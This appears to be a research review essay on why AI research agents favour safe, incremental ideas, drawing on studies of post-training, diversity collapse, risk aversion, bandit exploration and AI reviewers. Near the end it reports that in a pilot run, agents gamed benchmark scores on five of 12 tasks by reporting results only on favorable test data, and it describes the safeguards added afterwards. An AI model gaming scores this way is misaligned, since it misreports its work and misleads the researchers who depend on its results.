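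Their full list of experiments gives only mixed support for this claim. In the second phase, a new attention mechanism (a way for the model to weigh its features against each other) lowered accuracy by 0.91 points. Three experiments later, the agent began a run of five changes to settings. This looks like a retreat, but the first change raised accuracy by 0.28 points and the next three adjusted similar settings, so the agent may have been following up a success. In the third phase, the worst failure cut accuracy by almost 15 points, and the next experiment introduced another attention mechanism, which worked. By then, the instructions required bold ideas, which may be why the agent did not retreat.

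In the final experiments, the agent stayed close to an idea that had already worked. After one attention mechanism improved the model, the agent tried five variations on it, all of which failed. During this stretch, the agent called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was another variation. The sixth attempt was substantially different and also failed, and the researchers then ended the project.

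The tests in this project were weak too. The agent kept several changes that raised accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which is one image in a standard test set of 10,000. The research brief suggested checking how much results vary between repeated runs, but the agent never proposed this itself.

Safdar and Saadeldin recommend five changes:

- reserve some proposals for neglected directions or earlier versions
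- require a new mechanism at regular intervals
- develop several designs in parallel
- recheck old findings when the dataset or model size changes
- have the agent keep a short summary of what it has learned

They call these hypotheses for future studies, since they come from one run of one agent with no human comparison.

### Why did the agents retreat?

Agents might drop ambitious ideas because they misjudge the power of their tests, misjudge how much time and money they have left, or prefer safe results. Each of these causes would lead to different behaviour.

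An agent that misjudges statistical power should trust weak positive results as well as weak negative ones, and several did. The personality agent trusted quick results of both kinds, and the architecture agent kept changes that gained only a single image. The overconfidence that Garikaparthi and colleagues saw in their GPT-5 agent also fits this pattern. A preference for safe results would not explain why agents trust weak positive evidence.

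But misjudged power can't explain why the PFN agent never resumed its search. Its own AI reviewer pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not rule out a better one. The agent still had money, yet it kept its conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion.

The agents could check their remaining time and money at any moment, and according to the logs they often did, so they probably had not simply lost track of their resources. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents know how many hours are left but not how much they can do in an hour, because they learned from text about human work. The personality agent's behavior supports this idea. It had declared its paper finished, but when it got an extra day, it ran a nine-hour test of a new method on three processors. The test failed,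 but the agent had been willing to try something larger. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, spent its money too fast and still ended with a negative result, so unspent money is not a necessary part of the pattern.

The nine-hour test is also evidence against a general preference for safety, as is the agents' habit of starting with their boldest idea. The AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' negative papers, so writing them was not a safe route to acceptance. They were safe only in that a heavily qualified negative claim is hard to prove wrong. Post-training could have taught the models to favour such claims, but these runs can't show that it did. The architecture agent's reported retreat after its bold ideas failed would be the most direct evidence of a preference for safety, if somebody counted how often it happened.

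An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by interrupting agents just as they drop an ambitious idea. One group would learn the statistical power of the test it had just run. Another would learn how many full-sized experiments it still had the time and money to run. A third would learn that a careful but unsuccessful attempt at the ambitious idea would earn the same grade as a successful one. The message that most often brought agents back to the idea would suggest the main cause.

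## Do models imitate the typical published paper?

Learning from text about human work may distort an agent's sense of time, and it could also shape which ideas the agent thinks of. If most machine learning papers add a component to a known method and report a gain on a standard benchmark, a model trained on those papers might propose the same kind of project.

A base model learns to assign a probability to each possible next word. Its average error is lowest when these probabilities match how often each word comes next in similar text. This alone doesn't make the model favour typical papers, because drawing at random from accurate probabilities should produce ideas as varied as the literature. If three-quarters of papers propose a new method, three-quarters of the model's ideas should too.

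A model has to exaggerate what is common to be narrower than the literature. Halving the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, squares the probabilities of the model's options and rescales them. Two options at 75% and 25% would move to 90% and 10%, and always taking the likelier option would raise it to 100%. Post-training can have a similar sharpening effect. The hypothesis therefore has a plain version, in which models reproduce the mix of published work, and a sharpened version, in which they overproduce its most common kinds.

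### What the typical paper contributes

Counts of published papers partly support this picture of the typical paper. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences and classifies 92% as empirical. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) sorts 1,046 papers from a Brazilian AI conference by contribution. From 2015 to 2025, 39% presented an algorithm, 36% a model, 23% an empirical study and 2% a survey. The empirical share is small because a paper with both a new model and experiments counts as a model paper.

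A regional conference may differ from the leading ones, where other studies describe less routine work. According to *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), 56.2% of papers at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, question an assumption in earlier work and change direction as a result. In *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), the most common pair of strategies is to diagnose a limitation and then represent the problem in a new way that avoids it. These labels may overstate how original the work is, since researchers have good reason to present a small change as a challenge to an assumption. None of the four studies counts papers that add one component and report a benchmark gain, so it is still unclear how typical such papers are.

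If models imitate the typical published paper, their ideas should cluster around common topics, different models should converge because they learn from much the same papers, and agents should fall back on libraries and methods that were common in their training data. The earlier comparisons of AI and human ideas found clustering and some convergence, but similar post-training could also cause models to converge.

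### Old libraries and familiar methods

The best evidence for the third prediction comes from four research attempts that Trehan and Chopra describe. Modules running on Gemini 2.5 Pro developed and evaluated the ideas, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, and the fourth produced a paper on detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), which Agents4Science accepted. Trehan and Chopra report six failure modes. One is bias toward training data, and the others are drifting from the plan, losing track of earlier decisions, declaring success too soon, lacking specialist knowledge and judging experiments poorly.

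The bias was clearest in the choice of software. Claude Code kept using an outdated command for Modal, a cloud computing service, even though its instructions included the current documentation. When told to search for the newest version of a library for the card game Hanabi, it installed the version from its training data without searching. After an error, it often treated the newer library as the cause and went back to the old one.

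In another attempt, the central method was to combine a learned model of an environment with a search through possible sequences of actions. Training ran into time limits after 1% of the steps, and the agent switched to a simpler, standard actor-critic method, in which one component chooses actions and another rates them. The agent described the replacement as closer to cutting-edge research.

The software errors show that habits from training can override instructions when an agent carries out an idea, but not that they affect which idea it chooses. People made the final choice of all four ideas, after consulting the researchers who wrote the papers behind them. The actor-critic method was also faster, so the agent may have picked it to save time. Trehan and Chopra list training-data bias as a main problem in two of the three failures and in the success, whereas all three failures involved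 drifting from the plan.

The literature may also mislead models by leaving out failed approaches. Trehan and Chopra quote Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who used GPT-5 Pro on mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős and found such models too confident in existing methods. Mathematicians rarely publish why an obvious approach fails, so models are trained on few examples of such failures. This could explain why an agent tries a known method on a hard problem, but not why it would choose an easy problem.

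### Proposals from 2025 and papers from 2026

*IdeaTaste* tests whether agents imitate the typical published paper when they choose ideas. It compares more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with 11,566 human papers published between January and August 2026. It covers machine learning systems, code generation, world models (programs that learn to predict how an environment changes) and automated research.

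Six models wrote the proposals under four conditions. Some agents received only a description of the area, and some also received a topic. Others saw a list of the area's most common tasks and methods. The rest received a topic and could read other agents' proposals.

A language model summarised each paper and proposal in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model compared each human paper with the five most similar proposals and counted a part as matched if at least one of them shared it. Each part had a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part, so rarer matches counted for more. Among human papers on machine learning systems, 28.3% shared a problem with another paper and 4.0% shared an approach, so the weights were 1.8 for the problem and 4.6 for the approach.

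By this measure, the human papers matched each other on about 12% of the weighted parts, compared with about 2% for the AI proposals. Across all settings, the AI proposals averaged 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on cited papers. The table shows the unweighted matches in automated research for two models with assigned topics.

| Part of a human paper | Matched by another human paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
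|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 19.1% | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| Motivation | 38.3% | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Approach | 4.5% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

*IdeaTaste* concludes that models find the directions a community pursues far more easily than its concrete approaches. DeepSeek did, reaching 18% of the human rate on problems but only 10% on approaches and 3% on plans. But Llama reached about a third of the human rate on problems, motivations and approaches alike, so its shortfall was not specific to approaches.

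The models also had help in finding those directions. The researchers labelled each document in automated research with its tasks and methods. They gave some of DeepSeek's agents topics, assigned in proportion to how common they were in earlier papers, and let them read each other's proposals. The tasks these agents missed accounted for 5.5% of the human papers' task labels, compared with about half of those labels when agents had no topics. Even with topics and access to other proposals, the agents missed about half of the human papers' combinations of task and method.

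The human papers had two advantages in this comparison. Each could match any of the 1,135 to 5,187 other papers in its area, while a group of AI proposals usually numbered 300. Human authors could also read new work during 2026. The researchers removed the first advantage for two models by generating as many proposals as there were human papers. Matching rose slowly and levelled off well below the human level.

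### Why this counts against plain imitation

A model that reproduced the mix of current human work should match the 2026 papers about as often as those papers match each other. A model might instead imitate older papers, which make up more of its training data, but the researchers found little sign of that either. In automated research, 3.4% of the 2026 papers shared an approach with one of the most similar earlier papers, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% of DeepSeek's proposals, depending on the condition. The human rate is higher partly because research groups continue their own earlier projects.

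Possible exposure to the 2026 papers did not help the models match them. Four of the six models came out in 2026 and may have trained on some of the papers, yet they reached 14% of the human level on ideas, compared with 26% for the two older models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose training data ends in March 2026, matched papers from before and after that date about equally well once the researchers adjusted for how often the human papers matched each other.

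Llama's proposals matched more human ideas than any other model's, but expert reviewers gave them the lowest overall rating of the six models, 22.5 out of 100. Llama may have matched so many because vague proposals match other work more easily than detailed ones. A low match also doesn't prove originality, because the automatic comparison checks only the five most similar papers and could miss borrowed methods of the kind that Gupta and Pruthi's experts found.

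The unmatched proposals were also not generally good ideas that people had overlooked. Eleven reviewers assessed 96 proposals and 96 human papers without being told which were which. On expected success, they rated the unmatched proposals 26 points lower than unmatched human papers, compared with a gap of 15 points for matched pairs. The gap between proposals and papers probably overstates the difference in judgment, because the human authors had already tried their methods. The blinding was also weak, since the reviewers identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated.

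The evidence fits the sharpened version of the hypothesis better. AI proposals in *IdeaTaste* generally consisted of new methods even more often than human papers did, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the share was at least 99% in every setting. The researchers left the sampling temperature at each provider's default, so they did not cause this by reducing randomness. Automated research was a partial exception, but it also showed exaggeration. Building benchmarks accounted for 7% of the method labels on human papers and 27% of those on DeepSeek's proposals without topics.

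Sharpening can't explain all the differences between AI and human ideas. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, synthesis of existing approaches was rare among human ideas but several times more common among AI ideas. Sharpening should make a rare category rarer, so the prompt is a more likely cause.

Models seem to imitate the form of a paper more than its content. An example in *IdeaTaste* involves language models made up of many "experts", only a few of which work on each word. On a device with little memory, the system has to keep loading experts from slower storage. The human paper, ReMoE, retrains the part that selects experts so that it reuses recent ones. A proposal from Qwen3.8-27B, called TopicRoute, leaves the model unchanged and adds a component that predicts which experts a prompt will need. Its stated goals are a response that starts at least 30% faster and a comparison with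 seven existing methods. TopicRoute fits the description of a typical machine learning paper almost perfectly, but its approach differs from ReMoE's. *IdeaTaste* picked this case as an illustration, and another Qwen proposal did match ReMoE's approach, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

### When a program reviews the ideas

The typical paper can also influence an agent through the program that judges the agent's ideas. The AI Scientist compares its Automated Reviewer with human conference decisions, and other systems use similar reviewers before any experiment runs. Trehan and Chopra, for example, shortlisted ideas with four reviewer prompts, one based on the NeurIPS guidelines. If such a reviewer scores conventional work higher, an agent could generate bold ideas and never pursue them.

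Even a program that copied human reviewers perfectly would be poor at spotting unusual work. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that review scores at ICLR did not correlate with a citation-based measure of disruption, meaning how far a paper redirects later research. Reconsideration didn't help either, as the 280 papers that ICLR rejected and later accepted had a median disruption score of 0.758, compared with 0.759 for papers it had never rejected.

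Language models may favour conventional work more than human reviewers do. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had nine open-weight models review published papers and compared the scores with each paper's later record. Both people and models gave slightly lower scores to more disruptive papers. The correlation between score and disruptiveness was −0.09 for people and reached −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b. The models also tended to give higher scores to papers that drew on familiar combinations of earlier work, while people tended to give them lower scores.

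A correlation of −0.21 is weak, but a strict filter magnifies its effect. If scores and disruptiveness both follow a bell curve, an agent that keeps the top-scoring 10% of its ideas would keep 10% of the most disruptive ones with a neutral reviewer, but only about 5% with a reviewer that has this correlation. The correlation comes from the most negative of the nine models, and the estimate assumes that the pattern for finished papers also holds for ideas.

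In the same study, the models' scores rose slightly with a separate measure of novelty. The original version of that measure gives the most novel papers the lowest values. If Akella and colleagues kept that scale, this result would also show a preference for familiar work. If they reversed it, the result would seem to point the other way.

Other studies suggest that AI reviewers overlook novelty but don't penalise it. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) compares the aspects of a paper that experts and models focus on. The models nearly always matched the experts' attention to validity, but the best of them, OpenAI's o1, picked up only 11% of the cases in which experts focused on novelty. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Machado's study of 139 Austrian grant proposals. Proposals that people rated as more novel were more likely to be selected by people,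 but not by GPT-4o. Both o1 and GPT-4o are older models, and newer ones may do better.

AI judges can also be too generous. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, AI judges consistently rated AI-generated research questions as highly novel, although experts preferred the human ones. Many of the AI questions were narrow or closely tied to their source, and the judges often missed this unless the researchers tested for it explicitly. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a similar problem with whole papers. AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human ones on the same topic and kept giving low scores to some human papers that people valued.

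These findings fit indifference to novelty better than a consistent penalty on it. A filter that ignores novelty would leave the share of bold ideas roughly unchanged, unless bold ideas also look less valid or less likely to work. In that case, a reviewer that focuses on validity would reject them for those weaknesses.

Adding more AI reviewers may not correct such an error. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours checking reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The AI reviewers did about as well as the top-rated human reviewers on correctness, significance and evidence. But their comments overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did, so a panel of only AI reviewers would offer a narrower range of views.

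Reviewers and authors could also push each other toward conventional work. In a mathematical model by Liu and colleagues, authors choose between exploratory research and research aimed at acceptance, and reviewers choose between careful reading and quick signals of quality. The advantage of research aimed at acceptance is α + βy, where y is the share of reviewers who rely on quick signals. With illustrative values of α = −2 and β = 5, exploratory research is the better choice for authors until y passes 40%. Beyond that point, authors submit more conventional papers, which adds to reviewers' workload and makes quick signals more attractive. The community can settle into either exploratory research with careful reading or conventional research with quick signals, depending on where it started. The result is theoretical, and Liu and colleagues do not estimate where any real conference stands.

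Grant applications written with AI may already be shifting somewhat toward familiar work. Northwestern University's *AI is changing who wins research grants* reports that US federal proposals with stronger signs of AI use were closer to recently funded projects, and that their content had changed as well as their wording. At the National Institutes of Health, such proposals were also more likely to win funding. But researchers who use AI may have preferred safer projects to begin with.

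### Changing the papers in the training data

The clearest test of imitation would be to change the model's training data. Researchers could continue training two copies of one base model, one on the usual mix of papers and the other on a set of the same size with many more papers that pose a new question. Both copies would then receive the same post-training, if any, and the same prompts.

If imitation causes the bias, the second version should propose new questions more often, including in fields that its extra papers did not cover. If both versions still mostly propose changes to the method, the cause is more likely to be post-training, the prompt or the scaffold. Generating a few hundred ideas from each version would take little compute, but two training runs can differ by chance, so researchers would need to train several models on each set of papers.

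No published study appears to have done this. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) comes close, since it trains small Qwen models on examples that pair five to seven earlier papers with the key idea of a later one. Its experiments test whether this training improves ideas, how it combines with literature search, and whether the skill carries over to other fields. They do not compare sets of papers with different kinds of contribution.

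Other researchers have varied the papers in the prompt, which takes much less compute than retraining. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the supplied papers from differences between models and from chance. *Read, Grep, and Synthesize* (2026) finds that models benefit from seeing papers with a variety of mechanisms but don't reliably use the reason each paper was chosen. Such experiments can show how much an agent depends on the papers it is given, but they don't change the habits it acquired in training.

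## Does post-training make models cautious planners of research?

Post-training could limit an agent's research in two ways. It could narrow the range of ideas, so that a thousand runs return versions of the same few projects, or it could make the model cautious, so that it prefers projects that are likely to succeed. Either effect could occur without the other, since a model could propose the same wild theory in every run, or a thousand different half-percent improvements.

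The evidence that post-training makes models cautious is mixed and comes from studies of gambles. The evidence that it narrows the range of their outputs is much stronger, although it comes mostly from stories, poems and short answers.

### How a taste for familiar text narrows a model

In one common form of post-training, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better, and that this preference is enough to narrow a model's output.

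Let b be the probability that the base model gives to an answer, and q the answer's true quality. If raters favour familiar text, the answer earns the reward

r = q + α log b

where α is the strength of the raters' preference. (The full formula has a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt and cancels out.) Developers maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and β sets the size of the penalty. By a standard result, the tuned model's probability t is then proportional to b × exp(r/β). Since exp(α log b / β) is the same as b raised to the power α/β, substituting r gives

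t ∝ bᵞ × exp(q/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If α is above zero, γ is above 1, and tuning exaggerates whatever was already likely.

Suppose the base model has three equally good research ideas. If α equals β, γ is 2, so tuning squares their probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%.

| Idea | Base model | Squared | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 0.36 | 78% |
| Less familiar | 30% | 0.09 | 20% |
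| Rare | 10% | 0.01 | 2% |

The rare idea can still become as likely as the familiar one if its quality is higher, but the raters' bias increases the quality advantage it needs. Without the bias, that advantage is β × ln 6, or about 1.8β. With a power of 2, it is β × ln 36, which is twice as much.

Zhang and colleagues tested raters for this bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, yet raters tended to find the one with more predictable wording more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

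Equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear text may be more predictable, so α could partly reflect real quality. The estimates also can't go directly into the formula, because they use the log-probability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. The power of 2 is therefore an illustration.

The formula applies to exact texts, but one idea can be worded in many ways. Suppose the base model spreads 60% of its probability evenly over 1,000 wordings of one idea and 10% evenly over ten wordings of another. Squaring the probability of each wording makes the second idea almost three times as likely as the first. A preference for familiar text therefore favours ideas with a stock phrasing, which need not be the most common ideas.

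### How much variety post-training removes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers release a copy from every stage of training. Each version wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics and story writing. The researchers measured the average cosine distance between the answers, as Tang and Yang did for research ideas.

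The base model's answers had an average distance of 0.32. This fell to 0.12 in the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, and 0.11 in the Instruct version, which answers directly. The table shows each stage's effect as a share of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | −4% | −23% |
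| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | +4% | −5% |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Instruct started from the Think version that had finished its first stage, so the 38% is the loss that remained after new examples from more varied sources restored some diversity.

Think lost most of its variety while learning from 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models. Human raters had no part in that stage, so their preference for familiar text can't be the main cause of the loss. That preference may explain more of the loss in models that learn mainly from human ratings.

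Some of the variety lost in post-training consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on simple programming problems. In story writing, variety fell by 63%, yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

The models' wording often stayed varied, or became more varied, while the range of meanings narrowed. Research proposals can also repeat the same ideas in different words, as PolyWalker and PolyWalk-LR did in Tang and Yang's study.

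*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions. Asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the post-trained versions strongly favoured 7. The base model also produced 7 most often, but only by a small margin, so post-training seems to have exaggerated an existing tendency, as the formula predicts.

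West and Potts also had people compare short poems on four topics by the base model and two post-trained versions. People rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. Their overall preferences correlated at 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Four topics is a small sample, but training a model on such preferences would do little to reward originality.

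*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama-3-8B gave answers 3.15 times as diverse as the post-trained version's, but the post-trained version scored 5.95 times as high on quality. A researcher who switched to a base model for bolder ideas would have to discard many bad ones.

Post-training also does not always narrow the range of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that training on example answers can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reports that instruction-tuned models in the small SmolLM family produced more novel text than their base versions. A model can be novel without being varied, though, if it gives the same unusual answer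 every time.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

If every developer's post-training pushes toward the same familiar answers, using several models won't restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, the answers from a single model had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82.

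Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these figures lack a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

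In their own test of 15 models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. People might do the same, but neither team collected human answers. The results also come from finished models, so they don't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training and how much from training on the same text.

### Nobody has compared research proposals

No published study appears to compare the base and post-trained versions of one model on research proposals. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compares helper agents with and without extra training for their roles, but the models underneath had already been post-trained, even in the version called IdeaScientist-Base. The extra training raised novelty by 1.9% and proposal quality by 0.4%, so further training doesn't necessarily make proposals less novel.

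*More Than Can Be Said* (2026) offers a hint that models plan research cautiously. It gave a model a plain prompt and human inspirations from either inside or outside the proposal's field. With outside inspirations, the proposals became more feasible but less novel and less likely to have an impact. The model apparently fell back on ideas that were easy to carry out. The paper didn't test a base model for comparison, so it can't show that post-training caused this.

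Researchers could compare the Olmo 3 versions directly. Base models continue documents and don't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to present the task to every version as an unfinished paper that starts with the seed abstracts and leaves the new idea blank. Tang and Yang found a new research question in 10.5% of AI ideas. If the post-trained model matched that rate and the base model's rate were 15%, about 860 usable ideas from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The harder part would be judging the base model's ideas fairly, because many would be incoherent.

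### Smaller bets after alignment training

The clearest evidence that training can make a model cautious comes from finance. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, trained a small Mistral model on short exchanges that illustrated harmless, helpful and honest answers. They gave each version an imaginary $10 and asked it 100 times how much it would stake on a bet with equal chances of doubling or losing the stake.

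| Version of the model | Average stake |
|---|---|
| Before this training | $6.98 |
| Trained on harmless answers | $5.00 |
| Trained on helpful answers | $4.98 |
| Trained on all three kinds | $1.82 |

The fully trained version still staked the least when the instructions told it to love risk.

This bet is fair, so staking less does not lower the expected return. The researchers also gave the models historical returns and asked them to divide money between a US share fund and government debt. When the returns came from outside recessions, the portion put in the share fund fell from 53.7% before training to 34.9% after training on all three kinds of answer. When they came from recessions, it fell from 43.3% to 4.2%.

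The training set had about 135 examples, far fewer than a developer would use, and the starting model was not a pure base model because the company OpenPipe had already optimised it. The experiment therefore shows only how a small amount of one kind of training affected one model.

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, extended the work to 50 models and trained five of them, including GPT-4o. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its risk appetite by 2% to 8%. One of the new bets has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing the stake. The bet gains about 15 cents per dollar on average, so caution does cost money there.

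In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) found much smaller differences between base models and the versions their developers released for general use. They gave the models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, with neutral, bold or cautious instructions. Higher scores mean more willingness to take risks.

| Model | Neutral | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
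| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 |

With neutral instructions, all four models scored in the test's "average" band, with the post-trained models slightly lower. The post-trained models also responded much more strongly to bold instructions. This conflicts with the Mistral model's persistent caution, perhaps because ordinary post-training teaches a model to follow many kinds of instructions, while the 135 examples of good conduct used to train Mistral mostly teach restraint.

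The base models' scores may not reflect a preference, because a model that answers erratically tends to get a middling score. In a separate set of lottery questions, the best-fitting economic formula predicted 94% of the post-trained Llama's choices but only 70% of the base version's.

Developers can also train for caution on purpose. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) did this with a written description of a risk-averse character, and all four of its models also became more inclined to take rewards sooner. An agent with that side effect might favour small projects because they finish quickly, as well as because they are less risky.

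### Greedy choices among slot machines

An agent that is neither narrow nor averse to risk could still settle too early on the first thing that works. Researchers study this with bandit problems, in which a player has a limited number of plays on several slot machines that pay out at different unknown rates. The player has to divide those plays between exploring the machines and exploiting the best one so far. A greedy player always picks the machine with the best average payout so far.

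Suppose machine A pays out 50% of the time and machine B 60%. A greedy player tries each once, then always plays the one with the higher average so far. If A pays and B doesn't on those first tries, B's average is zero and A's will stay above zero, so the player never returns to B. This happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, however many plays remain. An agent that drops an ambitious idea after one weak test makes the same mistake.

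In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), GPT-4 played a game with five machines. In more than 60% of runs with one version of the prompt, it chose the best machine only a handful of times. With another version, it explored successfully, so its failure to explore depended heavily on how the researchers presented the problem.

Models can know the right method without following it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Google's Gemma2 27B reasoned correctly about which machine to try 87% of the time, but made the greedy choice in 58% of those cases. Kirgis and colleagues saw something similar in research agents, which often checked their remaining time and money and still stopped early.

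These figures don't compare base models with post-trained ones, so they can't show that post-training causes greed. The habit could come from the text that models learn from, or from the difficulty of keeping track of many results.

### What reinforcement learning does to exploration

The newest research agents get much of their training from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

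Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reduce diversity. When Olmo 3's developers applied it directly to the base model, the resulting versions kept an average of 93% of the base model's diversity. But in the Instruct version, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on school mathematics problems, which often have one dominant solution method. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on how much diversity is left when reinforcement learning begins.

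Losing variety can also slow later training. *PRISM* (2026) explains that when all of a model's attempts are variants of the same solution, there is no better attempt to reward, and improvement stalls.

The bandit experiments are just as mixed. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, reinforcement learning made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma2 model explore more and choose better machines. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) also found better scores after training, and the gains carried over to games six times as long. But the researchers examined the agents' choices and attributed the improvement to more sophisticated exploitation. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to explore.

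Whether post-training makes a model cautious in planning research depends largely on what earns the reward. In the earlier example, project A succeeds 80% of the time and is worth 1, while project B succeeds 5% of the time and is worth 40. A reward of 1 for any success favours A by 16 to 1. A reward equal to the project's value favours B, with an average of 2.0 per attempt against 0.8. But a batch of eight attempts at B would contain no successes about 66% of the time, and a training method that compares attempts within a batch would provide no signal from those batches.

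Jaffe and Sherburn's study of experiment design provides some evidence about what a score would reward. Submissions that followed a known recipe were the majority only in runs where the model needed more than twice as much computing as an expert. In all the more efficient runs, most submissions combined known parts. Training on such scores could move a model from adjusting a recipe's settings to combining known methods, but the study's runs contained no inventions to reward.

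### From gambles to projects

Research projects, unlike lotteries, don't come with stated odds. A model with no aversion to risk could therefore still choose a safer project over a riskier one because it underestimated the riskier one's chance of success. A cautious model that overestimated that chance would look bold. Even when the odds are stated, standard theories may not describe a model's choices. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither of the two main economic theories of risky choice fit the choices a post-trained Gemma model made between gambles.

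A small amount of caution could still change which project an agent chooses when two are close in value. B returns 1.0 per unit of cost and A returns 0.8, so an agent that treated a success worth 40 as worth less than 32 would switch to A. A difference as small as the one between the base and post-trained Llama scores might be enough to cause that switch, though nobody has tested whether such scores predict which project a model chooses.

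Story writing is more like proposing ideas, and its loss of variety is large. But that loss matters less to a researcher who needs one good project than to a funder who pays for many attempts, and the researcher may be better off with the post-trained model's more reliable suggestions. A narrow range of ideas and modest aims also do not always occur together, and they did not for GPT-5.4 in Tang and Yang's study.

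Studies of actual research agents give only limited support to the idea that they are generally cautious. Safdar and Saadeldin reported that agents retreated after bold ideas failed, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied began with their boldest hypothesis.

Most of the gambling and bandit experiments also used small models or models from 2024 or earlier, which had little or no training on long research tasks. It is unknown how much caution, if any, the models that now run research agents learned in post-training.

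## Do bolder instructions and wider search help?

Most people who run AI research agents can't retrain the model, but they can change its instructions and the way it searches for ideas. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test of bolder instructions, found that new instructions roughly doubled the agents' average gains, although most of the gains still came from routine engineering.

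### Twenty published models to beat

Zhong and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellows program, built a testbed called AGENT4SCI from 20 machine learning benchmarks in 11 scientific fields. The tasks include forecasting the carbon in forests and designing RNA molecules. For each benchmark, the researchers reproduced the best published model and asked an agent to improve its score. Each run lasted 12 hours on eight H200 processors, with no human help.

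The agents never saw the test data. A separate agent scored each result, and another checked the logs for cheating. In a pilot without these safeguards, agents had gamed the score on five of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results for only a favorable part of the test data.

The average gain over the published models was 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for Codex running on GPT-5.4. On each of the 20 benchmarks, at least one agent beat the published model, but no single agent did so on all 20.

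The most common change was hyperparameter tuning (adjusting settings such as the learning rate). Agents also made models larger or swapped a component for a stronger existing one. Tuning alone can't explain the gains, because on six of the benchmarks Opus gained only 2.8% on average when it was limited to tuning, and 19.9% when it could change anything.

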